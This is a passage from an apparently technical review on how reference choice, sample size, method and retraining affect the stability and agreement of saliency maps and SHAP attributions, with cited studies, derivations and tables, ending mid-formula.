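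Averaging over many references is the usual remedy for blind spots, because a pixel hidden by one noise image probably won't be hidden by the next. The 2020 article favours drawing the references from training images, since the model was fitted to such data, and Koenen and Wright's last simulation also supports averaging. But averaging can move a blind spot instead of removing it. The average of the black and white maps in the first example is (−0.4, 0, 0.4), which equals the mid-grey map, so the middle pixel now gets zero attribution. Taking absolute values before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores all three pixels the same. The user still has to choose what to average over and which sample to draw.

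A counterfactual reference is a similar input that gets a different decision. Myana and colleagues mention work by Zhuo and Ge (2024) that builds the reference by repeated counterfactual updates. Such a reference suits a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know how she differs from someone who would have been accepted.

Suppose the bank accepts scores of 16 or more, and the applicant has 14. She could reach 16 by lowering her debt from 2 to 1.33 or by having 4.8 years in her job instead of 4. With the first counterfactual as the reference, IG assigns all of the missing 2 points to debt. With the second, it assigns them all to years, so the two maps have a cosine similarity of 0. Both maps are correct, and she might find both useful. But IG can only give nonzero scores to features that differ from the reference, so the choice of counterfactual largely determines what the map shows.

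None of these proposals gives a reference that suits every use, so the choice has to start from the comparison the map's reader cares about. A customer may want to be compared with a typical accepted applicant. For a photograph there is often no obvious reference, so it is safer to compute maps with several defensible ones and report how well the maps agree.

### Keeping the reference out of other tests

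When a test measures the effect of something other than the reference, such as the training seed or a small change to the input, both maps should use the same reference. This takes more care with some references than with others. Haug and colleagues classify references by whether they are the same for every input (static) or can differ between inputs (dynamic), and by whether they are the same on every run of the program (deterministic) or can vary (stochastic).

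A black reference image is the same for every input and every run, so it causes no trouble. A maximum-distance reference depends on the input. If a small change to the picture moves a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51, its reference value jumps from 1 to 0, and in the adding model its IG score goes from −0.51 to 0.51, even though the model's output has hardly changed. A blurred copy also depends on the input, but it changes less abruptly. With either one, the tester can make the reference once, from the original picture, and use it for the altered copy too.

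If the reference is random, the tester should save the draw and reuse it, or at least fix its random seed separately from the other seeds. A second run with fresh draws then shows how much of the disagreement comes from the reference alone. With uniform noise, the adding model would score 1 in the first run and about 0.5 in the second.

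## How the reference sample changes apparent stability

In the adding model, two maps made from single noise images had a cosine of about 0.5. If each run averages its map over 10 fresh noise images, the expected cosine rises to 0.91, and with 100 it rises to 0.99. Only the size of the reference sample changes, while the model, the picture and the kind of reference stay the same. Anyone reporting an agreement score for a method that averages over references therefore has to report the sample size too.

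Two reference samples can give different saliency maps for two reasons. Random samples from the same population differ by chance, and the resulting noise in the maps shrinks as the samples grow. If the samples come from different populations, such as all past loan applicants and only the accepted ones, the maps also converge to different maps as the samples grow, so larger samples don't remove that difference.

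### Noise and a changed target in one example

Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, computed SHAP values for a model that adds up four features, using the input (1, 2, 3, 4). Their reference sample was first a single all-zero row, then 100 rows of random values between 0 and 10. In this model, a feature's SHAP value is its own value minus its average in the reference sample. With unlimited random rows, every feature would average 5, so the target SHAP values are −4, −3, −2 and −1.

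| Feature value | All-zero reference | Target for random rows | Result with 100 random rows | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −3.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | −3.23 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | −2.34 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −0.93 | 0.07 |

Changing the population moves every score by 5 and reverses the ranking by absolute size. Sampling noise moves the scores by at most 0.34, about what to expect when the average of 100 such values has a standard error of 0.29. Two separate samples of 100 random rows would give maps with a cosine of about 0.99, while the cosine between the two targets is −0.67. Near-perfect agreement between repeat runs is therefore no evidence that the sample came from the right population.

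Geada and colleagues consider both sets of values correct but find the second less intuitive, because leaving a term out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero. They add that for real models nobody knows in advance what effect leaving out a feature should have, so the all-zero row isn't a general solution.

### How averaging raises agreement

Let $\mu$ be the target. The map from one random reference is $\mu$ plus a deviation that averages to zero over the population, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of that deviation. For two independent references, the deviations cancel on average in the product of the two maps, so the expected product is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. They don't cancel in the length of each map, whose expected square is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2$. The cosine between two single-reference maps is therefore about

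$$c\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Averaging over $K$ independent references leaves $\mu$ unchanged and divides $\sigma^2$ by $K$. The first formula gives $\sigma^2/\lVert\mu\rVert^2=(1-c)/c$, and substituting this yields

$$c_K\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2/K}=\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}.$$

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how much more reliable a test becomes when it has $K$ times as many questions.

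| Cosine between single-reference maps | $K=10$ | $K=100$ | $K=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The same model, input and population of references can yield a cosine of 0.2 or 0.96, although most readers would take the first as a sign of failure and the second as a sign of robustness.

The derivation assumes that the references are independent draws from one population and that the two runs don't share any. A hundred frames from one video are closer to a handful of independent images, so they reduce the noise less than the formula predicts. The derivation also treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. This works well when many features contribute to the noise, but when the input is a table with only a few columns, individual scores can lie far from the prediction. The formula describes signed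 maps, so a tester who takes absolute values after averaging has to measure the curve instead of calculating it from the formula.

Increasing $K$ also doesn't reduce every kind of noise. Expected gradients draws a random point on the path along with each reference, so the formula still works if $c$ comes from single draws of both. But SHAP software often evaluates only a random selection of coalitions and uses the same selection for the whole reference sample, so adding references doesn't remove the noise from that selection, and agreement levels off below 1.

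If the target is zero everywhere, $c$ is zero and no sample size improves agreement. In the adding model, this happens when the picture is uniformly mid-grey and the references are noise. The scores shrink towards zero as $K$ grows, but the pattern of scores never agrees between two runs.

The same reasoning can separate the two reasons for disagreement. Suppose repeat runs with samples from population A have a cosine of $r_A$, repeat runs with B have $r_B$, and runs with one sample from each have $r_{AB}$. The cosine between the two targets is then about

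$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}.$$

If the repeats reach 0.70 in both populations and the mixed pairs reach 0.60, the targets have a cosine of about 0.86, and noise causes most of the mixed pairs' shortfall from 1. If the mixed pairs reach only 0.35, the targets have a cosine of 0.5, so the choice of population changes the map substantially.

### Reusing one sample in every run

If two runs share a fraction $s$ of their references, they also share part of their noise, and the expected cosine becomes

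$$\frac{Kc+s(1-c)}{1+(K-1)c}.$$

With $c=0.2$ and $K=10$, the cosine is 0.71 if no references are shared, 0.86 if half are, and 1 if all are ($s=1$). This last value is the same for every $K$, even for a single reference. Repeat runs on one saved sample therefore show none of the sampling noise, although it is still in the map.

Researchers can easily reuse the same reference sample by accident. Geada and colleagues note that SHAP tutorials commonly use the first 100 training rows as background data. Code that does this uses the same rows in every run. If the file is sorted by date or outcome, those rows also come from a narrower population than the full training set, which changes the SHAP values being estimated.

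*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports perfect stability for SHAP on a customer-churn dataset and a diabetes dataset, where repeat runs gave almost identical scores. Either a reused reference sample or a very large one would produce this result, so readers can't interpret such a stability score without knowing how the references were chosen.

Random samples from a small pool also overlap. Two samples of 100 rows from a training set of 313 share about 32 rows on average. As $K$ approaches 313, the runs must converge on the map for those 313 rows. Another 313 people from the same population might give a different map.

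A saved reference sample is the right choice for testing something other than the reference, but the resulting score holds only for that sample. Repeating the whole test with a second saved sample shows whether the conclusion depends on which sample was used.

### Early checks of sample size

Erion and colleagues checked how many references expected gradients needed before they compared it with other methods. Their synthetic dataset had 1,000 rows and 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome was a linear function of the features. They explained every row with different numbers of references and measured the mean absolute difference from the scores with 1,000 references. The scores had settled by 100 to 200 references, so they used 200.

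One synthetic dataset with a linear rule can't establish a number for other models. Features with nearly equal scores can also swap places even when the mean difference is small. Erion and colleagues used only one reference per example when they made the attributions part of a network's training, but there the noise averages out over many training steps, which doesn't happen when a user computes a single map.

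*An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used SHAP to explain a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. At each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 patients, the researchers drew 100 random reference samples and used each one to compute SHAP values for 13,476 other patients. The variance of these values, summed over all 21 variables in their results, fell from about 1,657 with 100 reference patients to 130 with 1,000. This 13-fold drop is fairly close to the 10-fold drop expected from averaging over ten times as many reference patients.

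Rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute SHAP value and split each ranking into quarters. The Jaccard index for the members of each quarter rose from an average of 0.868 with 100 references to 0.924 with 1,000. They also adapted BLEU, a score from machine translation, to measure how often the same neighbours appeared in the same order, and this score rose from 0.432 to 0.644. Their version takes a fourth root, so a quarter with a score of 0.71 has only one matching pair in four.

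They conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in between. With 1,000 references, the Jaccard index was 0.936 for the top quarter of variables, 0.855 for the second, 0.911 for the third and 0.993 for the bottom. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because variables can leave a middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one.

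Yuan and colleagues advise using as many references as the available compute allows. Computation grows in proportion to the number of references, so a pilot run with 100 shows how many are feasible. They studied only one dataset and one network, and they do not determine the best sample size.

Explaining many patients doesn't make up for a small reference sample. In the adding model, a sample that happens to have a high average for one feature lowers that feature's score by the same amount for every patient, so averaging over patients doesn't remove the error. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) varies the number of rows explained instead. It compares overall SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 rows with a ranking from up to 600 and finds them already stable at the smaller sizes. This helps in deciding how many rows to explain, but not how many references to use.

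### Why rankings settle later than values

Suppose the target scores of two features are both positive and differ by $\Delta$, and that the difference has a standard deviation of $s$ across single references. After averaging over $K$ references, the standard deviation is $s/\sqrt K$. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, one run puts the two features in the wrong order with probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt K}{s}\right),$$

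where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below $z$. Two independent runs disagree on the order with probability $2p(1-p)$.

If the gap between two features' scores is a tenth of the single-reference noise, two runs disagree on their order 27% of the time with 100 references and 4% of the time with 400. Halving the gap quadruples the number of references needed for the same rate of disagreement. If the scores are exactly tied, two runs disagree half the time at any $K$. The cosine and the L2 distance barely change when two nearly equal scores swap places, so they can appear stable at a much smaller $K$ than a list of top features does.

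### Repeated SHAP runs on the same model

Hwang and colleagues studied the effect on four tabular datasets: German Credit, Diabetes, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. The last covers 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on payments. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset, from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a transformer network for tables.

Hwang and colleagues used two separate random seeds. The model seed controlled training and model selection, and the explainer seed chose the background rows. They varied only the model seed in one set of five runs, and in another five they kept one trained model and varied only the explainer seed. Each run used 100 background rows. Each set gave ten pairs of explanations per person, and they reported the share of all these pairs whose disagreement exceeded a threshold.

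On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, changing the model seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer seed. The reverse was true on the two large datasets. A likely reason is that models trained on more data resemble each other more, while the reference sample stayed at 100 rows.

With the model fixed, the result depended heavily on the measure. For L2 distance, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Comparing the top three features gave different results, shown here for FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows.

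| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 790 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 313 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 36,768 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 36,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the first two datasets, most of the changes involve lower-ranked features, but on Give Me Some Credit, 67.7% of borrowers had at least two different top features across the five runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a probable reason is that some features have similar scores, which fits the calculation above, but they didn't measure the score gaps between neighbouring features for individual borrowers.

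A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. For one German Credit applicant, the model predicted bad credit with probability 0.94, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. Credit amount ranked first in one run and sixth in another. This is an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs.

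On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the noise in each score by a factor of four, but the share of pairs that disagreed fell by a factor of only 2.6.

Hwang and colleagues attribute only part of this variation to the background rows. These results come from Kernel SHAP, where the seed setting for coalitions had no effect when the program sampled only some of them. German Credit's 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, and the program evaluated at most 1,024. When every run used all 790 training rows as background, the top three features still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. On Diabetes, the program could evaluate all 256 coalitions, and the disagreement disappeared with the full background. The program could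 also evaluate every coalition on Give Me Some Credit, so the changes there probably come from the background sample.

### What the null models add

The thresholds come from two null models. For L2 distance, Hwang and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total at random among the features. They set the total $T$ to 0.4 and let $r$ dominant features, a third of all features rounded down, receive a share $\rho$ of it on average. A concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how closely each random split follows these averages. For two independent splits among $d$ features, the square root of the expected squared distance is

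$$T\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{d}m_i^2\Big)},$$

where $m_i$ is the average share of feature $i$, which is $\rho/r$ for a dominant feature and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for any other. They tried $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, and took the lowest result as the threshold. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, that works out at about 0.125. The maps from 100 random background rows differed from those with the full training background by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average, so two runs would have to differ far more than usual to exceed the threshold.

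The total of 0.4 is an average across the datasets and is probably too high for most borrowers on Give Me Some Credit, where defaults are rare and predicted probabilities are usually low. Scores that add up to a small total can't be far apart in L2 distance, even if their proportions differ greatly. The 0% is therefore partly a result of a loose threshold. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't establish that the explanations are robust, and that the null model doesn't match each person's total.

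For rankings they used a Mallows model, which generates noisy copies of one central ranking $\pi_0$. The probability of a ranking $\pi$ is proportional to

$$q^{\,\text{number of pairs that } \pi \text{ and } \pi_0 \text{ order differently}},$$

so $q=0$ always returns the central ranking and values near 1 return almost any order. They simulated 20,000 pairs of copies for each of $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and used the lowest average distance as the threshold.

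This comparison uses two copies of one ranking, which are related, so it doesn't give a chance level in the earlier sense. Hwang and colleagues also chose the range of $q$ because 0.4 roughly matched the variation they had observed, so the comparison can't provide a standard for acceptable disagreement that is independent of their data.

But the choice of $q$ hardly matters for the top three features. The threshold is about 0.3 for German Credit, and replacing one of three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so any change in the set exceeds the threshold. The 49% is therefore the share of pairs with different top-three sets. Two random sets of three from ten features would differ in 119 of 120 cases, so the explanations for Give Me Some Credit are much more consistent than chance, but a borrower who asked twice would still get a different set about half the time.

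Hwang and colleagues warn that the ranges from their parameter sweeps are not confidence intervals. The ten pairs for each person are not independent, because each run appears in four of them.

### Samples that repeat well but miss the target

K-means appears to solve the problem. It groups the training rows into clusters, and the cluster centres serve as background data. Kernel SHAP weights each centre by the size of its cluster. The centres hardly change between runs, so the explanations hardly change either.

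Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with those from the full training background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with random rows. Across the five models, the average L2 distance to the full-background result was 0.026 to 0.051 with K-means, roughly three to eight times as large as with random rows. (The decision tree gives the clearest comparison. Some of the neural networks had slightly different outputs in the sampled and full-background runs, so the background may not be the only cause of their differences.)

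K-means changes the target because it averages inputs instead of maps, and these gave different scores in the earlier example of two past loan applicants. With one cluster, K-means would replace those applicants with their average. The results would be the same in an additive linear model, but they can differ in a model with interactions or thresholds because the cluster centres leave out much of the variation within each cluster.

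Geada and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about K-means. On California house prices, they compared random rows, 100 K-means centres, and all 16,512 training rows as backgrounds for explaining a random forest, and found the three explanations highly similar. They judged this from a plot of the SHAP values, where small differences are hard to see even if they change the order of the features. The two results may therefore be compatible, though the datasets and models also differ.

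Geada and colleagues' fourth background was a set of generated inputs for which the model predicts about the lowest house price in the training data. Nearly all the SHAP values computed against it were positive, because most features raise the price above that minimum. They deliberately changed what the values were measured against, because they wanted an explanation relative to the cheapest houses.

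Another method, compress then explain (CTE), picks actual training rows that together resemble the full distribution. On Give Me Some Credit, it stayed closer to the full-background result than K-means did, but it only reduced the share of pairs with a different top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

### A similar pattern in samples of prompts

The direction of a vector can also stabilise before the ranking of its entries when the sample consists of prompts. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied when a language model refuses a request. They fitted a linear model that predicts refusal from 75 features of the network's internal activity, with one weight per feature. Unlike a saliency map for one input, these weights describe behaviour over a whole set of prompts, and the prompts are used to fit the linear model rather than as references.

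When the fit was repeated on three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, the weight vectors from any two samples had a cosine of 0.79 to 0.81, and 77% to 80% of their weights had the same sign. Any two vectors shared between two and four of their five largest weights (a Jaccard index of 0.25 to 0.67).

All three samples came from one pool of 5,500 prompts, so any two of them share about 730 prompts on average. Fits on independent samples would probably agree somewhat less. Habibi and colleagues call these comparisons indicative rather than conclusive and recommend larger samples.

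### Choosing the sample size

Before choosing $K$ and taking measurements, the tester has to decide which population the references should represent, because no sample size can correct a wrong choice of population.

1. Draw independent samples from that population with no rows in common, and compute a map from each for the same inputs. Fifty or a hundred inputs are usually enough for a first look.
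2. Repeat this for several sizes, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and plot the agreement between runs against $K$. Use the measure that fits the map's purpose, for example top-3 overlap if people will see three reasons.
3. Compare the maps at each size with a map from a much larger, separate sample drawn at random from the same population.
4. Choose the smallest $K$ at which both kinds of agreement are good enough for the purpose, and report it together with the population and the way of sampling.

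These measurements can take a lot of computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor for a single run that explained 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows. With IG and exact Shapley values, a tester can save time by reusing maps, because the map for a sample is the average of the maps for its individual references. The tester can compute 2,000 single-reference maps once, then group them into 20 separate samples of 100, six of 300 or two of 1,000.

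The tester can also get $c$ from the single-reference maps and draw the predicted curve next to the measured one. If $c$ is 0.1, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.92 at $K=100$, 0.97 at 300 and 0.99 at 1,000. A measured curve well above the prediction suggests that the runs share references. A curve that levels off below 1 suggests another source of randomness. If that source is coalition sampling, the number of coalitions needs to increase as well.

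In the third step, the cosine between a map from $K$ references and the map from a very large sample should be about $\sqrt{c_K}$, because the large-sample map has almost no noise. If repeat runs at $K=100$ have a cosine of 0.92 with each other, each should have a cosine of about 0.96 with the large-sample map. A much lower value suggests that the way of choosing references has changed the target, as K-means did.

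Five runs per size may be too few, since one unusual sample affects four of the ten pairs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* found that its own stability scores for SHAP and two other methods changed little with the number of runs, but on one dataset five runs appeared to overestimate how well the features were separated. With the grouping shortcut, using ten or twenty runs at the smaller sizes would add almost no computation.

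For some inputs, two or more features are nearly tied, so the list will keep changing at any practical sample size. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting each feature's median score, its range of scores and ranks, and how often it reached the top three. The applicant whose credit amount moved between first and sixth place would then see that range instead of just the rank from the last run.

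## Comparing maps across methods, retrained models and altered inputs

A saliency map depends on the trained model, the input and the method. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, sort agreement tests by which of the three changes. The map also depends on the baseline. If the baseline changes along with the method, a tester can't tell which of the two changed the map.

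| What the tester changes | What has to stay the same | How to measure the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Trained model, input, output explained, reference, treatment of signs | Run each method twice with new random draws |
| Trained model | Method, input, output explained, reference, and everything in training except the factor under test | Explain one model twice |
| Input | Trained model, method, output explained, and a reference made once from the original input | Explain the original input twice |

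It is easy to overlook that the maps being compared should explain the same output. If one retrained classifier classifies a digit as a 7 and another classifies it as a 1, maps for the predicted class explain two different scores. Müller and colleagues avoided this by keeping only inputs on which both models predicted the same label. A tester can instead explain the "7" score in both models, which keeps every input in the test. The maps should also all explain either the raw class score or the probability, because a class's probability depends on the scores of the other classes as well.

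The noise check comes first because its result can make the rest of the test pointless. Müller and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on the same models and inputs, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The average L2 distance between repeat maps was about 83,000 with 25 sampled coalitions, their software's default, and 0.45 with 50. This is probably because Kernel SHAP fits a linear model with one unknown per feature, and 25 samples can't determine 30 unknowns. On a dataset with 16 features, 25 samples gave a distance of only 0.61.

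### Different methods on one model

Data scientists often run several methods on the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 who use explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-one counted a different set of top features as disagreement, 19 a different sign, and 18 a different order among the top features. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Twenty-four thought the raw values from different methods couldn't be compared.

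Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods on tabular, text and image data. For the methods that use random sampling, they either sampled until the maps converged or used far more samples than earlier work recommends, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement.

On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Top-k overlap was higher than the stricter rank agreement, but much of that gap would appear even between unrelated rankings. Any two lists of five from seven features share at least three, and unrelated rankings share 71% of their top five on average. Their average rank agreement is one in seven, or 14%, at any list length. On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, it is 5%. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement there than on COMPAS, and they suggest that the larger number of possible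 rankings is one reason.

Comparing pairs of methods on the same data avoids this problem, because every pair then has the same chance level if chance is defined as the agreement between unrelated rankings. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG. But the gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with gradient times input and IG.

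Saliency methods can disagree even on a linear model, which is easy to understand. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, which are the same for every applicant. Gradient times input and IG with an all-zero reference return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature. A feature with a large weight and a value of zero therefore ranks at the top of the first two maps and at the bottom of the other two. This disagreement doesn't show that any of the maps is wrong.

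The image results are harder to interpret. The Spearman correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored superpixels, and 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely the image is divided, but the two pairs also use different methods. Averaging the IG and SmoothGrad maps over the same superpixels would help separate the effect of resolution from that of the methods.

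Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of COMPAS maps to 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which map they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Participants judged 68% of the pairs to be mostly or completely in disagreement, but this isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree in practice, because the study used pairs chosen to cover a range of agreement.

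### Should a good method agree with the others?

Some researchers have also used agreement to evaluate methods, counting it in a new method's favour if its rankings correlate with those of an established one. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and argue that people should stop using it.

They compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP and attention weights on five text datasets, with 500 randomly chosen test inputs from each. They used two kinds of model: a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Wherever a method needed a reference they used the padding token, the filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. The methods other than attention had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.43 with one another on the recurrent network and 0.11 on DistilBERT. (These averages leave out each SHAP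 version's comparison with the method on which it is based.)

A shared reference was not enough to make the methods agree. With the padding token as the reference, IG and DeepLIFT had a mean correlation on short film-review sentences of 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Koenen and Wright found that different references cause most of the disagreement in small fully connected networks, but this doesn't seem to carry over to DistilBERT.

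Part of the shortfall may be noise. Grad-SHAP, one of the SHAP versions, is closely related to IG but uses random sampling, and with a single reference the two should approximate nearly the same values. On DistilBERT their mean correlation was only 0.39 to 0.55, depending on the dataset. If too few random draws caused this, even two Grad-SHAP estimates of the same map would have correlated at far below 1, and comparisons that involve Grad-SHAP should be judged against that lower maximum.

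The comparison with attention has a different weakness. On full film reviews, the recurrent network's accuracy was 0.872 with learned attention weights and 0.874 with equal weights for every word. When the learned weights make so little difference to accuracy, there is little reason to expect them to match a map of what the output depends on.

In a longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues make three objections to grading methods by their agreement. First, the established methods don't agree with each other, so a new method can't be expected to agree with all of them. Second, maps that look alike can rank the words in unrelated orders. For one sentence, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the mean Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.01. Third, grading by agreement assumes one ideal ranking, although several may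 be equally good. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, nobody can say which word matters more.

The last objection carries most weight, because low agreement would be informative if there were a single ideal ranking. Suppose methods A and B order a pair of words in opposite ways. Exactly one of them then differs from the ideal ranking $I$ on that pair. So A and B can't disagree on more pairs than the two of them together get wrong, and without ties

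$$\tau(A,I)+\tau(B,I)\ \le\ 1+\tau(A,B).$$

The inequality holds for each text, so it also holds for averages. IG and DeepLIFT have a mean correlation of 0.05 on DistilBERT, so their average correlations with any ideal ranking add up to at most 1.05, and at least one of them is no higher than 0.53. High agreement doesn't guarantee that either method is close to the ideal ranking, because both can make the same mistake.

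*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) offers some evidence that there is no single ideal. Afifi used the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT to explain networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the location that a method ranked highest changed the network's decision about equally often for all three, with averages within 0.02 of each other. Yet the methods disagreed about which kind of constraint mattered most. For one type of network, the gradient ranked vehicle capacity and demand highest, while IG ranked delivery times highest. Similar averages don't prove that both methods were right about any particular decision, but they make it hard to dismiss either one for disagreeing with the other.

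Neely and colleagues still see a use for measuring agreement, because if two methods agree poorly, a user can't treat them as interchangeable, even when they share a name. For example, the mean correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP over both models was 0.28.

### The same method on retrained models

Two models can make the same predictions from different features. If a dataset records each person's height in two identical columns, a model that uses only the first column can make the same predictions as a model that uses only the second. Their gradient maps are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Both maps are correct, and a method that returned the same map for both models would be wrong about at least one of them.

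Something similar happens in ordinary training. Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news articles. Networks trained on the same dataset saw the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Among the models within 5% of the best accuracy, the predicted probabilities were nearly indistinguishable, with an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps still differed widely in most cases. The choice of reference can't explain this, because Müller and colleagues used a zero reference for every method that needed one. Sampling noise may explain part of it. For each method, they used the same number of samples for all models, and SmoothGrad's 100 samples were too few for the maps to settle for 12 of the 99 selected models on one tabular dataset.

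A scientist who uses a saliency map to study a disease needs a result that doesn't depend on one training run. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested whether smoothing reduces this dependence. They trained two ResNet50 image classifiers on separate halves of a million photographs and compared the classifiers' maps of the same test images. They then averaged each map over 100 copies of the image with random noise added, using a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range. In other comparisons they used published networks with different training recipes or architectures.

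| What differs between the networks | Method | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 IoU, plain | Top-500 IoU, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training images | IG | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Training recipe | IG | 0.259 | 0.294 | 0.072 | 0.141 |
| Architecture (ResNet50, Swin-T) | IG | 0.172 | 0.202 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
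| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | IG | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Smoothing raised the intersection over union (IoU) of the top 500 pixels in all 16 comparisons. For the gradient maps in the first row, it roughly doubled the number of shared pixels, from about 57 of 500 to about 109. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, two random sets of 500 would share about five, so the smoothed maps agree far more than random ones would, though most of their top pixels still differ.

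SSIM alone would overstate the agreement between Grad-CAM's plain maps, which have an SSIM of 0.87 but a top-500 IoU of 0.11. Grad-CAM's maps consist of broad, smooth patches, and SSIM gives such maps high scores even when their peaks are in different places. After smoothing, the SSIM falls and the IoU rises.

Higher agreement after smoothing isn't necessarily an improvement. Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on how much a smoothed gradient map can depend on a single training example, and this limit goes to zero as the noise grows. But a map that ignored the network would also be perfectly stable. They also prove that the upper limit on a smoothed map's distance from the original map grows in proportion to the noise, and their experiments show the same trade-off. They call this distance a loss of fidelity, but it measures difference from the unsmoothed map, not faithfulness to the model.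 Comparing one network's smoothed map with the other network's smoothed map of a different photograph would show how much of the gain in agreement is specific to the image.

Ye and Farnia note that the published networks differ in their training recipes as well as their architectures, so a low score for ResNet50 and Swin-T can't be attributed to architecture alone.

Afifi compared retrained networks that build a delivery route for 50 customers one stop at a time. For each of six network designs, he trained four copies with different seeds and compared the gradient maps of every pair. The copies agreed on the most important location in 50% to 52% of cases. When he added up the scores within families of constraints, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, the copies agreed on the most important family in 63% to 99% of cases.

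Copies may agree more often on the broad explanation than on the detailed one because chance agreement is more likely at the broad level, so the higher figure doesn't show that the broad explanation is more reliable. Afifi doesn't report the chance level for either. Two random choices would match 2% of the time with about 50 locations, and 25% of the time with four equally common families. If both copies name capacity in 99% of decisions, whatever the situation, they will agree at least 98% of the time. His highest figure, 0.985, could arise in this way. To find out, a tester could compare the family that one copy names for a decision with the family that another copy names for an unrelated decision.

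In route planning, once two networks choose different stops, their next decisions start from different partial routes, so their maps explain different inputs. Feeding both networks the same partial route at every step would keep the input fixed, but Afifi doesn't describe how he matched the steps.

### The same model on altered inputs

Research on altered inputs began with a worry about sabotage. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call a map fragile if someone can find an image that looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label, but has a substantially different map. They searched for such images by solving

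$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel, and the same label,}$$

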